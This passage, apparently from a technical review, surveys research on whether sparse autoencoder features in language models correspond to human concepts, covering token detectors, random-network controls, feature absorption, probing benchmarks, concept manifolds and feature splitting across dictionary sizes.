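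The training method may be partly responsible for the low share. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that researchers usually train SAEs as if each token were independent of its neighbours, although the subject of a passage persists from one token to the next. It proposes rewarding the SAE for giving neighbouring tokens similar features. In the census by Wang and colleagues, however, an SAE of this type reached 16.8 percent, no better than the ordinary one. Averaging the model's activity over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens and training the SAE on the averages doubled the share to 34.8 percent. Averaging dilutes the contribution of any single word, so it should produce fewer features for single words.

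### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If many features are detectors for single tokens, an SAE might find plenty of them even in a network that has learned nothing about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

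| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | They replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance |
| Randomised, except embeddings | The same, but they kept the vectors that represent tokens at the input and the output |
| Step 0 | They used the model's published starting weights, from before any training |
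| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

The first three altered versions cannot have learned how words combine, but each token still enters the network as the same vector every time. The control removes this regularity too.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while scores for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored further below the trained ones. That fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

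The overlap does not seem to result from poorly chosen settings. It persisted when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the SAEs' size and sparsity. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained very small SAEs, which reconstructed the model's activity clearly worse but got similar interpretability scores.

A simple calculation shows how a random network can yield features that are easy to describe. Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, for example x = 2d₁ + 3d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

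Wx = 2(Wd₁) + 3(Wd₂)

The two directions have changed, but their strengths have not, and the same two will appear whenever the token occurs. An SAE can find Wd₁ as easily as d₁. The nonlinear parts of the network complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that a random MLP layer can preserve sparse structure or add to it. They left open which of these two effects matters more in the random transformers.

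In the printed examples, one feature from layer 12 of an untrained model fires on "trainers", whether the word means people at a tennis club, devices for practising medical procedures, or shoes. Another, from layer 28 of a randomised model, fires on the letters "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times* and in the surname Dovlatov. A third fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A judge can do well on all three because the marked token is the same in every example of a given feature.

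To capture the difference that the scores missed, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a feature's total activation that fall on each distinct token in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 20 different tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise, so features in the late layers still detected only one or a few tokens. The trained models also had some features with both high entropy and high scores. These are the best candidates for abstract features because they fire on many different tokens in a way that a description can predict.

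Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on many different tokens with no describable pattern. A feature for words that begin with "b" would also have high entropy, despite detecting only spelling. The bridge feature in Claude might have low entropy on English text if most of its activation fell on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", even though it also fires on Greek text about the bridge.

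The experiment shows that an SAE can get high average scores without having found concepts the model learned. It does not show that trained models lack such concepts or that SAEs fail to find them, and the researchers say they claim neither. But it complicates the comparison with neurons, because part of the features' advantage in automated tests may come from how easily an SAE recovers the identity of the current token, which it can do even in a random network that has learned nothing. Scoring the random networks' neurons as well would have shown how large that part is.

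In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only a limited distance from their starting values. In a third they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds at which features fire and the directions they stand for. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Since the language models were trained as usual, the features could still pick up learned concepts. The result is further evidence that the score depends little on what an SAE has learned.

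### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A better test for abstraction separates the word from the concept. Suppose three units all seem to represent industrial action because their strongest examples all contain "strike" in that sense. A researcher writes three kinds of sentences, 100 of each, and counts how many of each kind make each unit fire.

| Sentences | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
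| The concept with the word: "The miners' strike entered its third week" | 96 | 91 | 93 |
| The concept without the word: "The miners refused to go back to work", or a Spanish sentence with "huelga" | 3 | 84 | 5 |
| The word in another sense: "A lightning strike split the oak" | 94 | 4 | 6 |

Unit A detects a word, unit B detects a concept, and unit C detects the word in only one of its senses, like the feature for "the" in mathematics. As with the feature for "bank", a test using random texts on which the units are inactive could not tell the three apart. A test that kept the word but changed its sense would show that A detects the word, but C would be mistaken for a concept detector.

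If the sentences without the word all contain "union" or "picket", a unit that responds to a list of related words will seem to detect the concept. Translations guard against this, though a unit may miss a translation because the model handles the language poorly. The test also needs unrelated sentences, to rule out units that fire on nearly everything.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding version of this test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by finding those that fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions are also full of words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects one of these words would also meet that criterion. Wang and colleagues illustrate that "wait" is an unreliable sign of a change of plan, since someone can change plans without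 saying it, or use it in a sentence such as "Please wait by the entrance".

For each combination of model, layer and data, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. Into text that contained no reasoning, they inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active, though some of these increases were small. In the main experiments, the increase was large for 23 to 66 percent of features.

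They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detects, write texts that fit the guess but contain no reasoning, and rephrase the worked solutions that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original solutions. A rephrased solution counted against it if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find examples of both kinds. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

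This is strong evidence against trusting such labels without checking them, but it is a harsher test than the counts in the table. A feature that is right on 95 percent of ordinary texts might still fail a persistent search for counterexamples. "Reasoning" is also an unusually broad concept, which a model might well represent with many features together, as Ma and colleagues point out. The result is therefore only weak evidence about features for narrower concepts, such as a bridge.

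Wang and colleagues searched each SAE for the feature that best detected backtracking, in which a writer abandons one approach and tries another. They then rewrote the passages to remove giveaway words while keeping the change of plan. The best features of the two SAEs trained on single tokens recognised fewer than 5 percent of the rewritten passages, while that of the SAE trained on averages recognised 66 percent. The model's activity evidently contained the information, so the usual way of training SAEs was at fault in this case.

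*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features distinguish between senses of a word, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. The researchers checked whether the same feature was the most active one on the word in both sentences of a pair. In GPT-2 small, different senses were more likely to activate different features in deeper layers. A feature like unit C could also pass this test, so passing shows sensitivity to context but not necessarily an abstract concept.

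### Comparing units at the same depth

Several of these results change with depth, which matters for any comparison with neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues found that the share of a feature's activation that comes from its top 30 tokens was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones. Sun and colleagues saw a similar progression among dense features, which tracked position and parts of speech in early layers, were more conceptual in the middle, and tracked the spelling of the next word at the end. In the trained Pythia models, however, entropy kept rising with depth, so the late layers may differ between models.

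Neurons change across layers in a broadly similar way, at least up to the middle layers, where the studies of older models found more neurons that respond to the subject or language of a passage. Comparing features and neurons from different layers, as was done in Claude 3 Sonnet, can therefore be misleading. A fair test would use the same paraphrases, translations and changes of sense on neurons and features from the same layer. The studies described here tested only features. They found evidence that many features track words, but we can't tell from it whether neurons do so more often.

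## Testing single features against concepts that are known in advance

In most of the tests so far, researchers started from a unit and tried to work out what it means. They can also start from a concept whose instances they already know and look for the matching feature, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. This can reveal that a feature misses many instances of the concept, like the unit that fires on only a fifth of legal language. Reading only the texts on which the feature fires would not reveal this.

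The test treats each firing of a feature as a prediction that the concept is present. As in sparse probing, the feature's F1 score combines precision (the share of its firings that fall on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the more rigorous earlier studies of features had mostly measured only precision.

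### The feature for S that does not fire on "short"

Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words as their concepts. Nobody disputes which words begin with S, and language models can name the first letter of most words. The test measures whether a feature covers one concept completely, but because the concepts are facts about spelling, it doesn't measure how abstract features are.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the residual stream at the word being tested (here, "tartan"). For each letter they trained a linear probe, then picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE matched the probes' average F1 score. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

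In one SAE that Chanin and colleagues studied, the feature for S had an F1 score of 0.81 and fired on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Another feature, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. Its decoder direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards the probe's direction for S as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the answer S fell sharply. When they first removed the S component from its direction, switching it off made almost no difference. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a feature that anyone would have labelled as a detector of one word, an effect the researchers call absorption.

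The sparsity penalty rewards it. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. On "sun" the model's activity is s, and on "short" it is s + t. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction, and both would then fire at strength 1 on "short", for a total activation of 2. Alternatively, the first feature's encoder row could be s − t, and the second feature's decoder direction could be s + t. The first feature still fires at strength 1 on "sun", but on "short" its value is

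(s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

The second feature fires at strength 1, and its decoder direction supplies both s and t. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the incentive also holds for partial absorption. If the encoder row is s − δt and the decoder direction is t + δs, with δ between 0 and 1, the average total activation of the two features is

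p(2 − δ) + q

where p is the share of inputs that are "short" and q the share that are other words beginning with S. More absorption always lowers this, however rare "short" is. The proof allows decoder directions of different lengths. In an SAE that fixes them all at one, like that of Bricken and colleagues, the second feature would have to fire at √2, or about 1.41, which is still cheaper than 2. A top-k SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for something else.

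Absorption also appeared in small artificial datasets. When four known directions occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When a narrower direction occurred only together with a broader one, the feature for the broader direction did not fire when both were present. When the narrower direction came with the broader one 95 percent of the time, that feature did fire when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

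Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred SAEs on language models and found absorption in all of them, with more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which none of the main features fire and a single other feature clearly takes over.

The same incentive exists wherever one concept implies another, as "patent claim" implies "legal language", and many human concepts are related in this way. A feature for legal language could therefore fail to activate on some of the most recognisable kinds of legal text. But the measurements cover only spelling, so it is unknown how often this happens with abstract concepts.

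### How often a feature equals a letter

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how often an SAE has any feature that coincides with a letter. They ran 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, of two designs, three sizes and six levels of sparsity, on all 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. With 26 letters, this gave 936 pairs of SAE and letter.

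For each pair, they took the features that fire on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. They counted this feature as equal to the letter if at least 70 percent of the tokens it fires on begin with that letter. Only 5 percent of the pairs met this fairly lenient standard (9 percent for top-k SAEs and 2 percent for ReLU SAEs).

In 55 percent of the pairs, the feature covered the letter but also fired on many other tokens. Its median recall was 0.97, but it typically fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. If 1,000 tokens began with the letter, such a feature would fire on 2,700 tokens, including 970 of those 1,000. Its precision would be 970 / 2,700, or about 0.36, and its F1 score would be about 0.52. This is only an illustration, because it combines two figures that each summarise many different pairs. In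 most of the remaining pairs, the feature covered a second letter too, or no feature covered the letter without firing on more than half of all tokens.

When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the feature with the highest F1 score for each letter, 5 percent of the chosen features again equalled their letter. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on choosing features by recall first, which might have favoured broad ones.

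Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, and the feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers describe such features as detecting roughly "the letter near the start". A person could learn to apply this coherent pattern, but it isn't the category people use, and someone reading a few examples would very likely write down "begins with b". A rule that a language model wrote for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, with the numbers inside and outside the feature fixed in advance, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

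The information was available, since a probe on the same activity identified the first letter correctly 95.8 percent of the time. But some of the misses seem to come from the language model. Most of the tokens that these broad features missed were not English (Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", for example), and the probe also did badly on those.

Changing the sparsity does not solve the problem. In the largest top-k SAEs, Zhang and colleagues identified a main feature for each letter, using a method similar to Chanin and colleagues'. They also identified narrower features that fire mostly for that letter. The averages over all letters were as follows:

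| Active features per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the main feature fires when a narrower one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the main feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 score of the main feature | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters for which the main feature fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, absorption is common, and the main feature for a letter fails to fire on many of that letter's tokens. With 640, absorption nearly disappears, but the typical main feature fires on most tokens of about nine different letters. The middle setting is the best of the three, but its precision is still below one half.

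Features did better at some categories of meaning. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which one feature fires almost only on tokens where a broader feature also fires, such as features for Reuters and for CNN inside a feature for news media. When the broader feature fired on less than 1 percent of tokens, the narrower one was a kind of the broader one in 70 percent of the pairs they tested. But 87 percent of the narrower features lay inside a very broad one, and in those pairs the narrower feature was almost never a kind of the broader one.

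### Plain probes on 113 tasks

Letters are an unusual kind of concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no tasks on more varied subjects, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows logically from another. It compares classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained directly on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, and repeats the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

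Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 selected features, much like the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues had used on neurons. The researchers compared them with five standard methods applied to the original activity, one of which was also logistic regression. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

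With hundreds of classifiers to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, and compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, they did not beat logistic regression.

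This is strong evidence that features are not the best way to detect a concept when labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence about whether features resemble concepts. The main SAE probes combined many features and were compared with directions trained for the task, not with neurons, so the result doesn't show that features do worse than neurons. Other researchers have since tested neurons on the same tasks. An SAE's reconstruction also loses some of the model's activity, so Peng and colleagues consider some disadvantage unavoidable.

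Kantamneni and colleagues tested single features on recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations of them. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on English and did not fire on the French version at all. Its nearly perfect score on the original task came from detecting an English phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had passed the same kind of test, so the outcome evidently varies from one feature to another.

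Another feature fires on ungrammatical sentences, a fairly abstract category. Its AUC was only 0.76 on a well-known dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or not, partly because some of the labels were wrong. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset had marked as acceptable. A panel of three language models disagreed with the dataset's label on 25 percent of a sample, and on those sentences the single feature matched the panel's judgement more often than logistic regression or a probe with 128 features did. One likely reason is that the trained classifiers had learned some of the labelling errors, which a single feature has little capacity to do.

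### Concepts that one feature cannot cover

Some mismatches depend on how a concept is laid out in the model's activity. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents a review's rating as a position on a line from one star to five. A feature that fires below 1.5 picks out the one-star reviews. No single threshold picks out the four-star reviews, because other reviews lie on both sides of them, but they are the only reviews on which a feature that fires above 3.5 and another that fires below 4.5 are both active.

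Zhang and colleagues tested sentences from Yelp reviews. A linear classifier found one star the easiest rating to separate and four stars the hardest. Even for one star, the best ReLU feature in one set of SAEs had an F1 score of only 0.54. Requiring three features to fire together raised the score to 0.59.

A top-k feature is more flexible, because whether it fires also depends on the other features competing for the k places. But Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that a top-k SAE is poorly suited to a model in which some concepts need one dimension and others need several, because it uses the same number of features for every input. They conclude that each SAE design can find only concepts arranged in the way it assumes, and that the choice of SAE partly determines which concepts researchers see.

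In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously. They plotted the activity of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in a day, a year, a colour, an age or a temperature. In each case the points lay along a smooth curved shape, which the researchers call a manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, formed a ring. When the researchers moved the model's activity gradually from the point for Wednesday to the point for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers also changed gradually, so the shape seems to affect the model's answers.

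Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius one, and a feature's direction points at Wednesday, with an offset of −0.5. On a day at angle θ from Wednesday, its activation is

f = ReLU(cos θ − 0.5)

This gives 0.5 on Wednesday, about 0.12 on Tuesday and Thursday, and zero on the other four days. Covering the whole ring takes several such features, each covering one stretch. A feature with a large positive offset would fire on every day, so the fact that it fired would not identify the day.

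Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of tiling in SAEs of five designs. An ideal SAE would assign each manifold a small fixed group of features, about as many as the manifold has dimensions, whose combined activations would give a position on the manifold. The SAEs they tested spread each manifold over many more features, some of which overlapped or duplicated each other. For years, several features tracked the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

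Whether this counts against features depends on the concept. "Wednesday" is an ordinary human concept, and a feature for it would pass most tests. "Years ending in 7" is a category that people can apply but seldom use, and a feature that covers one patch of colour space may have no name. An accurate label for such a feature can still leave out the larger whole it belongs to. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several earlier disappointments with SAEs, including features that are hard to describe or that steer the model poorly.

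They also tried to recover the groups without labels, by modelling which features tend to fire together and which exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a shape they had not been looking for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

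### Overlapping features and human similarity judgements

If concepts are spread over groups of features, the whole set of features active on a word might match human concepts better than any single feature does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by repeating Shani and colleagues' comparison of language models with classic psychology experiments. In those experiments, people rated how typical things are of a category. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

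Shani and colleagues had measured the similarity of two words by the angle between the model's vectors for them. Bolik and colleagues replaced this with the overlap between the sets of active features:

overlap = features active on both words / features active on either word

If "robin" activates 60 features and "penguin" 50, and 30 are the same, the two words activate 80 different features in total, so their overlap is 30 / 80, or 0.375. The researchers then grouped the words by overlap and compared the groups with the human categories. The groups matched the categories to some extent, but no better than groups based on the model's own vectors. Within categories, the overlap between a word and the name of its category had almost no correlation with people's judgments of how typical the word was of that category.

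The second failure may not come from the SAE, because the model's vectors also reflected typicality poorly, and an SAE can hardly recover a distinction that the model does not make. The measure also ignores how strongly each feature fires, so a feature that barely fires counts as much as the most active one. But the experiment is evidence against the hope that features would reveal a human-like order that the raw vectors obscure.

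In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of 200 nouns and recorded the features active on the noun itself. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's original features stopped firing, and more adjectives switched off more of them. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" could be expected to keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Some loss is inevitable in a top-k SAE, since a new feature can become active only if another turns off, but SAEs without this limit also lost many.

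Absorption could explain part of this, if a feature for yellow tools replaced one for tools in general. The researchers doubt it is the main cause, because the losses were similar in a design meant to prevent absorption. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been detectable earlier in the network, mostly on the noun itself, so the model may have already used that information. Either way, the features active on a word at one layer are not a stable list of the properties people would attribute to the thing it refers to.

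### Improved designs and the case for discovery

One reply to these results is that better SAEs will remove the problems. Bolik and colleagues had the Matryoshka SAE in mind. During its training, a small part of the dictionary has to rebuild the model's activity on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. This pushes a general feature in the smallest part to fire on "short", because that part may not include the more specific feature that would otherwise fire in its place.

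This addresses the cause that Chanin and colleagues identified, but the gains on broader tests have so far been small. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the most recent being the Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that curved concepts remained fragmented. Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE, a design whose features can have curved boundaries and vary in number from one input to the next. They report that it finds concepts that the standard designs miss, but they also argue that no design will suit every concept.

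Peng and colleagues give a different reply. They accept that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts, and cite a second large evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, in which logistic regression, prompting and two other methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think this pessimism is misplaced, because the researcher supplies the concept in all of these tasks. They argue that an SAE is more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

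In one example, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

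Low recall does less harm when a feature is used only to suggest a hypothesis. Suppose a feature fires on only 40 percent of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector of protest headlines, but it can still suggest that protests matter. The researcher can then have every headline read and labelled for whether it is about protests, and test the hypothesis on those labels rather than on the feature. If the feature's description was wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail.

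Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the feature that best separated human writing from ChatGPT's fired mainly on full stops. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. They could have found this flaw with an ordinary logistic regression classifier, which was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. However, the classifier finds only one direction per task, while an SAE offers many candidate features at once, often with descriptions already available.

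Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts, such as steering a model's behaviour, more important than discovery. Their defence also requires less of features than the original claim did. A feature can lead someone to a human concept even if it misses most instances of the concept or fires on many other things, as long as its clearest examples suggest that concept.

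## Features that change with dictionary size and training run

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses how many features it will have and how many can be active at once, and the starting weights are random. These settings don't depend on any particular concept, so a feature that corresponds to a concept the language model uses should also appear in SAEs trained with other reasonable settings. But features can change a good deal from one SAE to the next. Neurons don't raise this problem because they are part of the model and are the same for everyone who studies it.

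### From one feature to several

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, the best-known kind of change. One of their dictionaries had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

If a larger dictionary splits a feature into several narrower ones, that alone is weak evidence against the idea that features match concepts. People also sort things at several levels of detail, and learning to tell labradors from poodles doesn't make it wrong to call them all dogs. The evidence would be stronger if larger dictionaries lost the broad category, or if the new features were combinations that nobody would treat as a category.

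Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

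If adding a feature to the smaller SAE improves its reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut the researchers treated a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They swapped the remaining features in groups for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

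Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of the 657 fires on "make sure". The smallest SAE had an average error of 3.29 on text that activates this feature and 2.70 on other text, so its dictionary was incomplete.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from the smaller ones at once, as if the SAE had merged them. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it does absorption. Suppose the directions for "French" and "legal language" are at right angles, with both present at strength 1. Two separate features have a total activation of 2. A single feature for French legal text, pointing midway between them, rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Covering 20 languages and 30 subjects this way takes 600 features instead of 50, which only a large dictionary has room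 for.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features were combinations of other features by training a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own features. The direction for Albert Einstein combined features related to him (science, famous people, astronomy, German and electricity) with one for the spelling of his name (words starting with a capital E). The direction for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

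As a check, GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of a feature's parts to one of five features. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, but the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough. The second SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained 45 percent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

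Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. This is a good argument against treating a dictionary as the list of a model's concepts, but a weaker one against the claim that individual features resemble human concepts, because human concepts aren't atomic either. For example, most people would explain who Einstein was by mentioning science and Germany.

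### Whether the broad features come back

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a language model can have a broad category even when the autoencoder splits it into narrower features. Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal set of features must meet under the standard training objective with an L1 penalty. One condition is that no feature fires only while another is active.

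If a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for labradors, both fire on labradors, which adds to the SAE's sparsity loss. The SAE can lower its loss by replacing the dog feature with one feature per breed (splitting) or by restricting it to dogs that no narrower feature covers (absorption). Either way, the features become mutually exclusive. Splitting therefore doesn't show whether a model represents labradors as a kind of dog, since a model that does would yield the same split features as one that doesn't.

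This objective also sets no limit on splitting. Whenever an input activates two features, a single feature pointing in exactly that input's direction could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, as in the example of French legal text. With unlimited features, the best dictionary can have a separate one for every input, though inputs in the same direction can share. Such a dictionary would be useless as a list of concepts. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but it means that a lower loss alone isn't evidence of better concepts.

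Dorrell checked his condition on about 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no pair of features that violated it on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words was active on much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere that one grammatical feature was active. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they don't account for the limits of a real SAE's encoder.

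In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the more hopeful prediction that broad features disappear only temporarily. They assume that a model builds each vector by adding a few directions, which they call atoms, from a very large fixed set. If the atoms are distinct enough and occur in enough combinations, a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features on one input to match the vectors exactly.

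They illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. This saves a word when describing the pair, but describing a tree alone then takes both "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". The person would have done better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

Real dictionaries are smaller than the full set of atoms and only approximate the vectors. For these, the researchers prove what they call the recovery principle. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of inputs in which each atom occurs, from the most common to the rarest. With suitable sparsity, a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i whenever

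pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant. As m grows, the sum on the right shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common. A second version of the proof covers families in which a broad atom is always active when a narrow one is, and there too a large enough dictionary has features for both.

The researchers compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the features matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 percent.

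They also found broad features that reappeared. For each word beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the Gemini SAE's "begins with a" feature fired.

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle-sized dictionary, most of those words activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. The largest dictionary had narrow features for all four beginnings and a broad feature covering all of them.

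Some features also came closer to human concepts as the dictionary grew. In the dictionary of size 4,096, one feature fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the Transformers films ("are autobots stronger than decepticons?"). The largest dictionary had separate features for the films and for electrical transformers.

The larger SAEs in these experiments could also use more features at once, up to 128 versus 32 for the smaller ones. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many as the largest, the broad "a" feature no longer disappeared in the middle. Tight sparsity may therefore cause more of the splitting than size does. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged between 35 and 44 active features at every size, so their results don't show what happens when a large dictionary can use more features at once.

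The type of SAE probably also affects whether features merge. Dorrell's SAE was trained with an L1 penalty on all activation, so merging features always reduced the penalty. In a top-k SAE, merging has little benefit when an input needs fewer than k features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extracted 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features from their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

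It is too early to apply this to ordinary language models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, and the researchers name residual streams as the next thing to test. Zhang and colleagues had already found that, in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, allowing many active features made the letter features far too broad. That problem is different from splitting but not much better.

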